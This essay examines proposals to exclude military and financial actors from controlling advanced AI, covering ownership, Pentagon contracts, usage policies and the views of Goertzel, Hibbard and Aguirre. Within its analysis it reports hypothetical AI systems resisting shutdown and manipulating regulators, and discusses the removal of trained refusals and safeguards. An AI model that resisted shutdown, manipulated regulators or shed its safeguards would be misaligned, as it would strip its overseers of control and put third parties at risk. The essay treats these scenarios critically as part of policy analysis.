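# Excluding military and financial actors from control of advanced AI

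## What would count as excluding military and financial actors?

"Advanced AI" loosely means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time and the more powerful ones that may follow. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train these systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). DeepSeek is among the leaders in China. Some researchers, developers and campaigners want to keep armed forces, financiers or both from controlling what these companies build.

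Control here means the power to decide how developers build a system, who may use it and for what. Excluding a class of actors means denying them that power, either entirely or for stated purposes. This definition is broad enough to include both a ban on all sales to armies and a single contract clause about one type of weapon.

Military actors are armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and the contractors that work for them. The most important one for American developers is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Financial actors are investors, banks, hedge funds, lenders and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). They may own part of a developer, lend it money, or have access to its models beyond what the public gets. Some companies are both military and financial actors. Microsoft, for example,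 held roughly 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and has long worked with the US military on classified systems, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

### How a frontier developer is organised and paid for

Training a model and answering millions of requests takes vast numbers of specialised chips. Developers rent much of this computing power, or compute, from other firms. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while investors cover the remaining costs and fund growth.

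According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the prospectus that Anthropic published in 2026 for its planned stock market listing shows that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $693 million. It has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and has committed to paying more than $475 billion for compute over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it cannot cancel. Five customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Some investors are also suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing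 ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A company that relies on investors, suppliers and large customers in this way has to keep them all content, and any of them might ask for something in return.

A company can separate formal authority from share ownership. Normally, a share carries both a claim on profits and a vote for the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation came out of the reorganisation with 26% of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft, yet it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The investors include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

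OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name some benefit to people other than their shareholders. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the company's shares lower because of this purpose.

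A public benefit corporation's legal duty to its mission is weak. In Delaware, where many American companies register, the state code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet that duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose, but it need not publish the report. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the intended beneficiaries, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The law therefore protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the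 mission but does little to make them do so. It also doesn't prevent banks from buying shares or armies from buying the company's products.

### Four routes to control

Owning a developer is the most obvious way to control it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owns xAI and has agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek newspaper report on the Pentagon's AI deals. A rule that only kept serving military officers off xAI's board would still leave the company owned by a military supplier.

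A customer can gain some control over an AI system without owning shares in its developer, through a contract that lets the customer decide how to use the system within agreed limits. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work. The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, with some exceptions. These include domestic surveillance of Americans and, where law or policy requires human control, the independent direction of autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action).

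A supplier can also have influence over an AI company that depends on it, though this is less visible. Mint reported that SpaceX's AI business stands to receive $120.5 billion from Anthropic for compute through 2029, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Being able to withdraw that much compute gives SpaceX leverage, but how much is hard to judge, because Anthropic has also signed deals worth around $110 billion each with Google and Amazon, and SpaceX would lose the income. Investors have similar leverage over any company that will soon need more of their money.

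Governments can also use the law. In 2026, after Anthropic insisted on contract limits that the Pentagon rejected, President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, Newsmax reported. That label bars a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. Neither step forced Anthropic to hand anything over, but both penalized it for refusing. Such penalties are milder than an outright order but might be enough to sway a company that depends on a few large customers.

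### Development, ownership and use

Excluding military and financial actors from advanced AI could mean barring them from developing it, from holding shares or votes, or from using it for certain purposes. These meanings are easy to confuse, and actual measures tend to achieve one without addressing the others.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for work that did not involve shares. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted, which Biddle and his outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the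 Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, meaning that a model should rarely decline to do what a user asks. This is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not that OpenAI supplied it, and OpenAI maintains that under its 2026 agreement it does not supply models without safeguards. Still, a customer that sets requirements for a model's behaviour has some part in developing it, and a ban on military shareholding would not have prevented that.

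Anthropic's own limits were an exclusion by purpose. The company took one of the 2025 contracts, which it announced as a two-year agreement to prototype AI for national security. It later refused to allow unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). If the Pentagon had accepted those two limits, it would have remained a customer and development partner.

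DeepSeek is the odd case on the financial side. It long relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. In 2026 it took outside money for the first time, about $7.4 billion. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. These terms are a very strict way of denying votes to outside financiers.

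It did not remove finance from the company, though. Liang, who held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the round, founded a hedge fund. China's state-backed AI fund invested around $150 million directly and, unlike the other backers, kept its voting rights. Investors can also put pressure on the company without votes. Some have pushed DeepSeek to find more ways of charging users, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A further round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026 included powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

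### Why "military AI" is hard to fence off

One problem with limits on use is that armies mostly want the same capabilities as everyone else. A technology that serves both civilian and military purposes is called dual-use.

Defenders and attackers, for example, both need to find flaws in software. For either one, a model reads a program's code, works out where the program mishandles some input, and writes a test that triggers the fault. The defender then repairs the fault, while the attacker turns the test into an exploit, a piece of code that uses the fault to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at understanding and changing complex software. If that is right, a developer probably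 cannot remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, because a model that is bad at finding flaws will also be a worse programmer. Training the model to refuse attackers helps only to the extent that it can identify them.

Anthropic instead restricted who could use the model, holding it back from general release and giving it to selected organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. These included the American bank JPMorganChase, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Targets Rising Cyber Threats From Advanced AI Models*. So a financial actor had a frontier model that the public lacked. Few people would object to the purpose, and the bank did not need a vote in Anthropic to get access.

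More routine work raises the same difficulty. The Pentagon's internal AI portal offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and a model that can summarise reports for an insurance company can also summarise them for an intelligence analyst. Much "military AI" is ordinary AI with a military user, so a rule against it has to depend on who is using the model and why.

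### Where the model runs

Whether a developer can enforce such a rule depends heavily on where the model is stored. A trained model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it.

Most leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models. Customers instead send requests over the internet to servers that the developer runs or rents. Anthropic delivered Mythos Preview this way, through its own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This lets a developer screen requests, update its filters and close accounts.

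Armies keep secret work on networks closed off from the public internet, so a model has to run on those networks to be useful for that work. Noury reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks, at the security grades it calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. The customer controls access to the records of use on such networks, so the developer sees only what its contract allows. OpenAI says it has kept much more oversight than the minimum. Its agreement covers classified work but confines the models to cloud data centres, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters and employees with security clearances stay involved. The agreement does not cover edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. This is OpenAI's account of its own contract, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

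Other developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, was the largest open-weight model yet, according to The Decoder. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which were part of the Pentagon's May deals, are also open. Users can inspect and modify them, which helps in tailoring them to defence work, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Once the weights are public, an army or a hedge fund can copy them, retrain the model to refuse less, and run it on its own machines without telling anyone. The publisher can attach a licence that forbids military use, but it can't enforce the licence by closing a user's account. DeepSeek's outside investors may have no votes in the company, but they can still download and use its model.

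## Who has proposed this, and for what reasons?

Few proposals would exclude both military and financial actors from control of advanced AI. The people who come closest tend to worry more broadly that a small group will control very capable machines, or that anyone will build them at all. Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and Anthony Aguirre all see the pursuit of money and military power as part of the danger, but each would restrict something different.

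### Goertzel: no single controller

Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly human ability across all kinds of thinking. He expects large companies to use AGI for money and large militaries to use it for power. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira he worries that the creators of the first AGI will be thinking about their own wealth and power instead of designing it for the good of humanity.

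Goertzel thinks the most dangerous period will fall between the first AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because people will still be trying to direct the machines for their own ends. He thinks that, realistically, either many groups around the world will each have an AGI, or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will each control one. He prefers the many groups, and regards a benevolent world government as science fiction. His answer is SingularityNET, a decentralised network with no central owner. This would exclude armies, companies and investors from ownership in a broad sense, because none of them would control the system alone, but they could still use it.

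Goertzel also wants AI development to go faster. Shapira asked what he would do with a dial that halved the time every developer needs to reach its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expects to reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government do. He plans to keep them from controlling AGI by building it first, which is optimistic given how much money they can spend.

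He has worked in both fields. The Milken Institute lists national security among the areas where he has applied AI, and he was chief scientist of Aidyia, a financial prediction firm. This work is consistent with his position, because he objects to a few parties controlling AGI and has never asked soldiers or traders to give up AI altogether.

### Hibbard: rules on what machines want

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*), comes nearest to naming both military and financial actors. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he wrote that the largest investments in AI at the time came from people who wanted an advantage in financial trading and people who wanted machines to replace soldiers. He called both motives "relatively innocent". He thought the real danger would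 come when one of these efforts produced a machine much more intelligent than humans, so he wanted a public movement to monitor both and demand regulation as their machines passed human-level intelligence.

Hibbard used "regulation" to mean rules on the machines' motives. In his theory, a mind learns mainly by trying things and repeating whatever earns a reward. Evolution set the rewards for humans, but designers can choose a machine's. Hibbard wanted those rewards to track the long-term happiness of all people, with priority for the least happy. A hedge fund could presumably still own such a machine, but it would have little apparent reason to want one, because the machine's rewards would also depend on the happiness of the people on the other side of its trades.

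He was stricter with armies, proposing a ban on intelligent weapons and citing the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents. The ban would deny armies one use of AI. Every developer would face conditions on what it built, but he was not concerned with who owned them. He opposed a ban on intelligent machines in general because he thought their benefits would be hard to resist and that outlaws could build them in secret.

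Hibbard later proposed publishing the designs of advanced AI, which would also give them to every army and trading firm. In *Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper, he argued that the people who design advanced AI and control its funding act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. He wanted the designs published because people who act for others are often tempted to serve themselves. He admitted that malicious people might use the designs, but hoped that well-meaning developers would stay ahead with help from democratic governments, which he believed had far more technological resources than any other institution. That belief was easier to hold in 2008, before private investment in AI overtook public investment around 2018 or 2019. Private investment has since become far larger, according to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

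### Aguirre: limits on everyone

Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He writes that many of the people building AGI want money, power or both. AGI attracts companies because it could replace workers one for one. Wages make up a large part of the world economy, which is about $100 trillion a year, so a company that captured even a small fraction of them would earn trillions.

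Governments talk in public about economic and scientific leadership, but Aguirre says military and intelligence leaders privately see AGI as possibly the biggest change in warfare since nuclear weapons and want to get it first. He gives no source for what they say in private, though he does cite a US commission on China that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

He would stop everyone, not just armies and investors, from developing the most dangerous systems. He proposes a legal cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on the computing that goes into an AI system's output, including its training. No developer had used that much when he wrote. Another cap would limit how fast a system can run. If a system is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, its developer would be liable for any harm it causes, even without proof of fault, and executives would be personally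 liable if they were grossly negligent.

The military and investors would both keep a role under these rules. Aguirre wants national security agencies to help build secure, controllable AI. He accepts that armies may put AI into weapons and command systems, but says it must be trustworthy and thinks current AI is not. Investors could make money from less dangerous systems. He argues that venture capitalists should welcome the caps because AGI would displace the startups they fund.

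### Would an AI inherit its owner's aims?

One argument for exclusion has three premises: whoever commissions an AI system decides what it will pursue, the system keeps those aims as it grows more capable, and armies and investors want things that are bad for most people. If all three are true, an AGI that armies or investors commission will be bad for most people too.

Goertzel has put this argument most directly. He told TechRadar that if one party controls AI when the breakthrough comes, that party's "narrow collection of interests" will shape the machine's mind. He asked Shapira to compare a warm, helpful AGI with an equally clever one built to help one country dominate all the others. On a common-sense view, the helpful one is more likely to grow into a superintelligence that treats people well.

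Goertzel is less sure that bad aims would last. He says he has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. He has looked for a similar argument that a nasty one would become compassionate and hasn't found it, though he thinks it could well happen. This is a good reason to be careful about how an AGI starts out, but it doesn't prove that the AGI would keep its first owner's aims.

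The premise that owners decide what a system pursues is also doubtful. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre points out that ChatGPT refuses to help design a poison, even for OpenAI's own employees. A model's behaviour depends on its training, which buying shares in the developer doesn't change. But owners can order different training, and customers can ask for it, as the Pentagon did when it sought models from OpenAI that would rarely refuse. So this argument gives a much stronger reason to keep armies and investors from setting a model's training goals than to stop them from holding shares without votes.

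Aguirre also raises a problem that affects every owner. He says nobody knows how to make an advanced AI reliably care about what people want, and that even a harmless goal, such as "make lots of money" or "reduce pollution", could lead it to gather resources and resist being switched off, since doing so would help with almost any task. If he is right, an environmental charity's AGI might be nearly as dangerous as a hedge fund's, and finding a better owner wouldn't help much.

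Not all soldiers and investors have bad aims. Aguirre is probably right that an army's AI would be deliberately bad for somebody, but most people would accept an army that defends its country against invasion, or a pension fund that invests for a steady return.

### Does rivalry reward cutting corners?

Another argument is that people who compete for profit or dominance should not control advanced AI because they will keep removing safeguards. Safeguards take time and money and can make a product less capable. If the first developer to build advanced AI wins most of the profit or military advantage, careful developers will lose to reckless ones.

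*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a forum post by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, gives the starkest version of this argument, claiming that the most reckless companies will always outperform the most responsible. In one example, a hedge fund's AI manipulates regulators to prevent limits on AI trading. In another, an army tells the AI in charge of a drone fleet to keep fighting no matter what, and the AI resists being shut down. A. Nobody thinks nothing can stop the race, and so doesn't propose excluding hedge funds or armies.

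The drone example confuses resisting the enemy with resisting the army's own commanders. An army certainly wants drones that the enemy can't disable, but it also wants to be able to call them back, and it would consider a fleet that ignored its commanders a failure.

The profit motive can encourage care in a similar way. A bank has little use for a model that invents figures, and a developer that sells unreliable products will lose customers. Aguirre accepts that competition often lowers costs, encourages different approaches and lets rivals monitor each other. His liability rules depend on the profit motive, because they make harm expensive enough that companies would rather avoid it.

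But customers only pay for the reliability they notice. A bank will soon spot wrong figures in a report, but it can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the harm would fall on others if it did. The profit motive should therefore offer decent protection against everyday errors but poor protection against rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. Keep The Future Human makes the related point that developers racing to make systems more capable have little time for the careful work that would keep those systems under control.

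Even if rivalry rewards cutting corners, excluding military and financial actors would remove only some of the rivals. Goertzel's project, which is neither military nor financial, would still be in the race.

### Would control of AI concentrate power?

A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers who will obey, and a factory owner needs workers. In 2005, Hibbard feared that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. *Temptation* (Hibbard, 2009) argues that security planners judge a threat by what an opponent could do as well as by what it intends. An army of robot soldiers could carry out a coup, so the public would have to take that threat seriously even if the army's present leaders meant no harm.

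If AI can do the work of soldiers and employees, and only a few people control the AI, those few no longer need anyone else's consent. Aguirre's account of companies that replace their workers is the economic version of this argument. The case for keeping control of AI away from armies and financiers is that they already have weapons and money, so they are well placed to become those few.

Hibbard thought rulers had less reason to hold back from using AI selfishly than from using nuclear weapons. Rulers who use nuclear weapons lose legitimacy and destroy factories and cities that they might want to keep. An elite that uses AI selfishly becomes stronger without that destruction.

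Hibbard worried about more than force. In a 2017 entry in his running list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he recommended two articles on what he most feared from AI. One was about AI propaganda and the other about Robert Mercer, a hedge fund manager with a strong interest in politics and the media. Hibbard added that the American left used the same techniques and had been better at them in 2008 and 2012.

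A common reply is that if several countries and companies have similar AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest. Shapira doubted that this would work with superhuman systems and suggested that one of them would probably try to conquer the others. Goertzel thought such an attempt was more likely before superintelligence than after it. He also wants many groups to have AGI during that earlier period, so his plan depends on the balance of power holding when he thinks it is weakest.

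Aguirre questions whether owning AGI would bring power at all, because he expects AGI to absorb power from its owners. If they can't control it, they have no great power to abuse, and the AGI endangers everyone. If they can control it, rival states will see a threat to their survival and may attack before it is ready. Both outcomes are terrible, but an army or a group of investors could gain lasting power over everyone else only if the AGI obeyed them. Excluding them would also leave someone else in control, most likely the unelected developers.

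### Do lethal and speculative uses do direct harm?

Armies use AI to help kill people, and traders use it to speculate. If those uses hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and better AI makes the harm worse, that is a reason to keep better AI from armies and traders, with or without AGI.

The case for excluding military actors is stronger than the case for excluding financial ones. Goertzel pointed out to Shapira that faulty code with access to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons could kill a vast number of people without being very intelligent. Hibbard worried that governments would find it easier to start wars if none of their own citizens had to fight. He also acknowledged the main counterargument, that robots already helped American forces find enemy soldiers at little risk to their own. He didn't try to settle the empirical question of whether the lives saved would outnumber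 the lives lost in extra wars.

There is less support for excluding financial actors. Aguirre warns that AGI could make markets too fast and complicated for people to understand or control, but he describes no case where this has happened. Automated trading can also help by making shares cheaper to buy and sell.

Much of the harm doesn't require advanced AI. An army denied every frontier model could still pick targets with simpler software. Aguirre counts a program that bids in auctions among the least worrying kinds of AI because, although it acts on its own, it can do only one thing. Many trading programs are similar. The harm depends on what the software does, so the natural remedy is a rule against particular uses, whatever the kind of AI. Such a rule would give no reason to stop JPMorganChase from using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software, or to stop a pension fund from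 buying shares in Anthropic.

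## Can developers keep the military out by their own rules?

A developer can restrict what people do with its models without waiting for a law. It publishes a usage policy, a list of what it does and doesn't allow, and makes every customer agree to it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all had rules or pledges against weapons or military work but have since dropped or loosened them. OpenAI and Google now supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

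### How developers enforce a usage policy

Suppose a missile manufacturer wants to use a model whose developer forbids weapons work. The contract gives the developer a legal right to object, but the developer first has to detect the breach. It can ask for a company name or payment details when someone opens an account, although the manufacturer might buy access through a reseller. It can also train the model to refuse certain kinds of request, and run filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block or flag suspicious ones. If the developer notices a breach, it can close the account.

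Most of these methods work best when the developer runs the model itself.

| Method | Developer's own servers | Closed military network | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Developer can check use against them | Still binding, but the customer holds most of the evidence | A licence applies, but the developer rarely knows who the users are |
| Account checks | Screen customers at sign-up | Little use, since the customer is the army | None |
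| Trained refusals | Work imperfectly | Work unless the customer obtains a more compliant model | Users can train them away |
| Filters | Developer runs and updates them | Depend on the contract | Users can leave them out |
| Cutting off service | Quick | Depends on the contract and on who hosts the model | Impossible |

On a closed network, a lot depends on what the developer negotiated. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, reads Google's terms as requiring it to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

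Trained refusals are also open to negotiation. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" in a document that the government released as a final contract. Biddle reported that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. Outsiders can't tell who is right without an undisputed copy of the contract.

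Secrecy makes breaches hard to discover. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers could notice misuse, but they may not be free to describe it to managers who have no clearance. In March 2026 six US senators wrote to OpenAI, Amazon and xAI to ask whether such employees had any way to alert their bosses (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Under OpenAI's amended contract, the engineers will also help government staff use the system and can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations, according to Biddle. It is hard to inspect people's use of a system properly while also trying to make it more useful to them.

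A developer may not know how the military uses its tools. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, he said he didn't know.

### What happened to the early bans

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis got Google to promise that the company's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. By 2025 Google had dropped that promise and was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. DeepMind had tried and failed to win more legal independence, so Google could drop the promise without DeepMind's consent. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a critical post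 on the forum LessWrong, calls the sale condition "a cautionary tale".

Google's ban came out of a 2018 staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help with targeting. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

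Google's promise covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and most of what an army buys from a software company has some other main purpose. While the promise was in force, Google was supplying Israel's military under a contract called Project Nimbus, which also provides AI tools to Israeli weapons manufacturers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

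OpenAI's ban was broader, because its usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted those words in January 2024, saying that it wanted simpler, widely applicable rules and that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. Biddle takes the deletion as a sign of how far the industry has strayed from its early promises about safety and shared prosperity. Eighteen months after the deletion, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon contract to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting.

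Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited military use, but Meta published the weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its rules. That was correct, but the licence had not prevented it. A few days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. It argued that wide use of American open models would strengthen the country's security and its position against China.

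Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive and now its chairman, defended the change by citing global competition for AI leadership, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that Google's values had not changed and that the benefits of any use would have to "substantially outweigh" the risks of harm.

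Google decides for itself whether a project passes that test, but the test seems to rule out some projects. In February 2026 the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of voice-controlled drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google can still turn down weapons work, but it gave up a public commitment that its employees and critics could hold it to.

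### Who supplies the Pentagon now

Eight companies have agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department announced seven of them on 1 May 2026: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup founded by former DeepMind researchers. It later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Anthropic is missing because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

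The Pentagon has replaced Anthropic quickly. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. All the work on Maven, which now runs on software from the defence contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael, who has an obvious interest in saying so, said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. Maven has continued after losing both Google and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer can keep its own model out of a military programme without doing much to stop the programme.

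The Pentagon insists on "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. Legal experts told Nolan that the law currently lets government agencies buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have AI combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life, and that this amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

OpenAI's original deal with the Pentagon in February led to protests by employees, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March the company published new terms that prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

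The clause on weapons is weaker. It applies only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control, and the department writes that policy. OpenAI says later changes won't matter because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published extract cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the sentence containing the prohibition is undated.

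OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements, and it criticises other developers for treating usage policies as their main safeguard. It argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they stay in cloud data centres. That prevents a drone from carrying the model on board, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to a drone.

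Google's terms look weaker still. Its contract says only that Google does not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that the contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer some real guarantee on surveillance, but pointed out that OpenAI had published only part of it and that the rest might undermine the published part.

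Less is known about the other suppliers. According to Newsmax, one unnamed company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The contract records Biddle obtained include a "System Oversight" section for OpenAI, which the government fully redacted, but no such section for Google or xAI. Those two companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may contain one.

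OpenAI says it made its deal because the military needs strong models as potential adversaries adopt AI, and because the company wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI developers. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, doubts the limits that developers advertise. She told Biddle that companies were still announcing firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the Pentagon. Autonomous systems include more than weapons, so the red lines and the contracts could be compatible, but no one can check because of the redactions.

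### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur on classified systems without Google knowing or being able to stop them, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. This was a better argument than one for stricter contract wording, which is of little use to a company that can't see what its customer is doing. Google made the Pentagon deal anyway. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the letter over Maven.

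Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried to work through the company's leadership. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a petition in which more than 250 DeepMind employees asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight for restrictions. Turner also wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and proposed a review body headed by Dean. Dean joined more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026), but he didn't champion Turner's proposal. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, though this is impossible to test. Dean left Google in August, and no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon.

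A Google director also quit in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on running electricity grids more efficiently, resigned in October. She told Biddle she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks employees have lost much of their influence. Layoffs have made them easier to ignore. Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which makes it harder for employees to organise. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

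Google was also less exposed to criticism for making a deal in 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Refusing would have looked less like following industry practice and more like taking Anthropic's stand, which the Pentagon had just punished. OpenAI's critics, who pushed for different terms, achieved more than Google's, who pushed for no deal at all. But OpenAI also faced a customer boycott, which probably mattered more to it than a petition.

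### How long the bans lasted

Google's promise on weapons lasted less than seven years, and its promise to DeepMind lasted about ten years at most. Meta's licence barred the US military for around sixteen months after the release of Llama 2 in July 2023. Each ban ended because the company that had made it withdrew it, and nobody outside the company had the power to object. None ended because a court struck it down or because the developer found that it couldn't write a workable rule.

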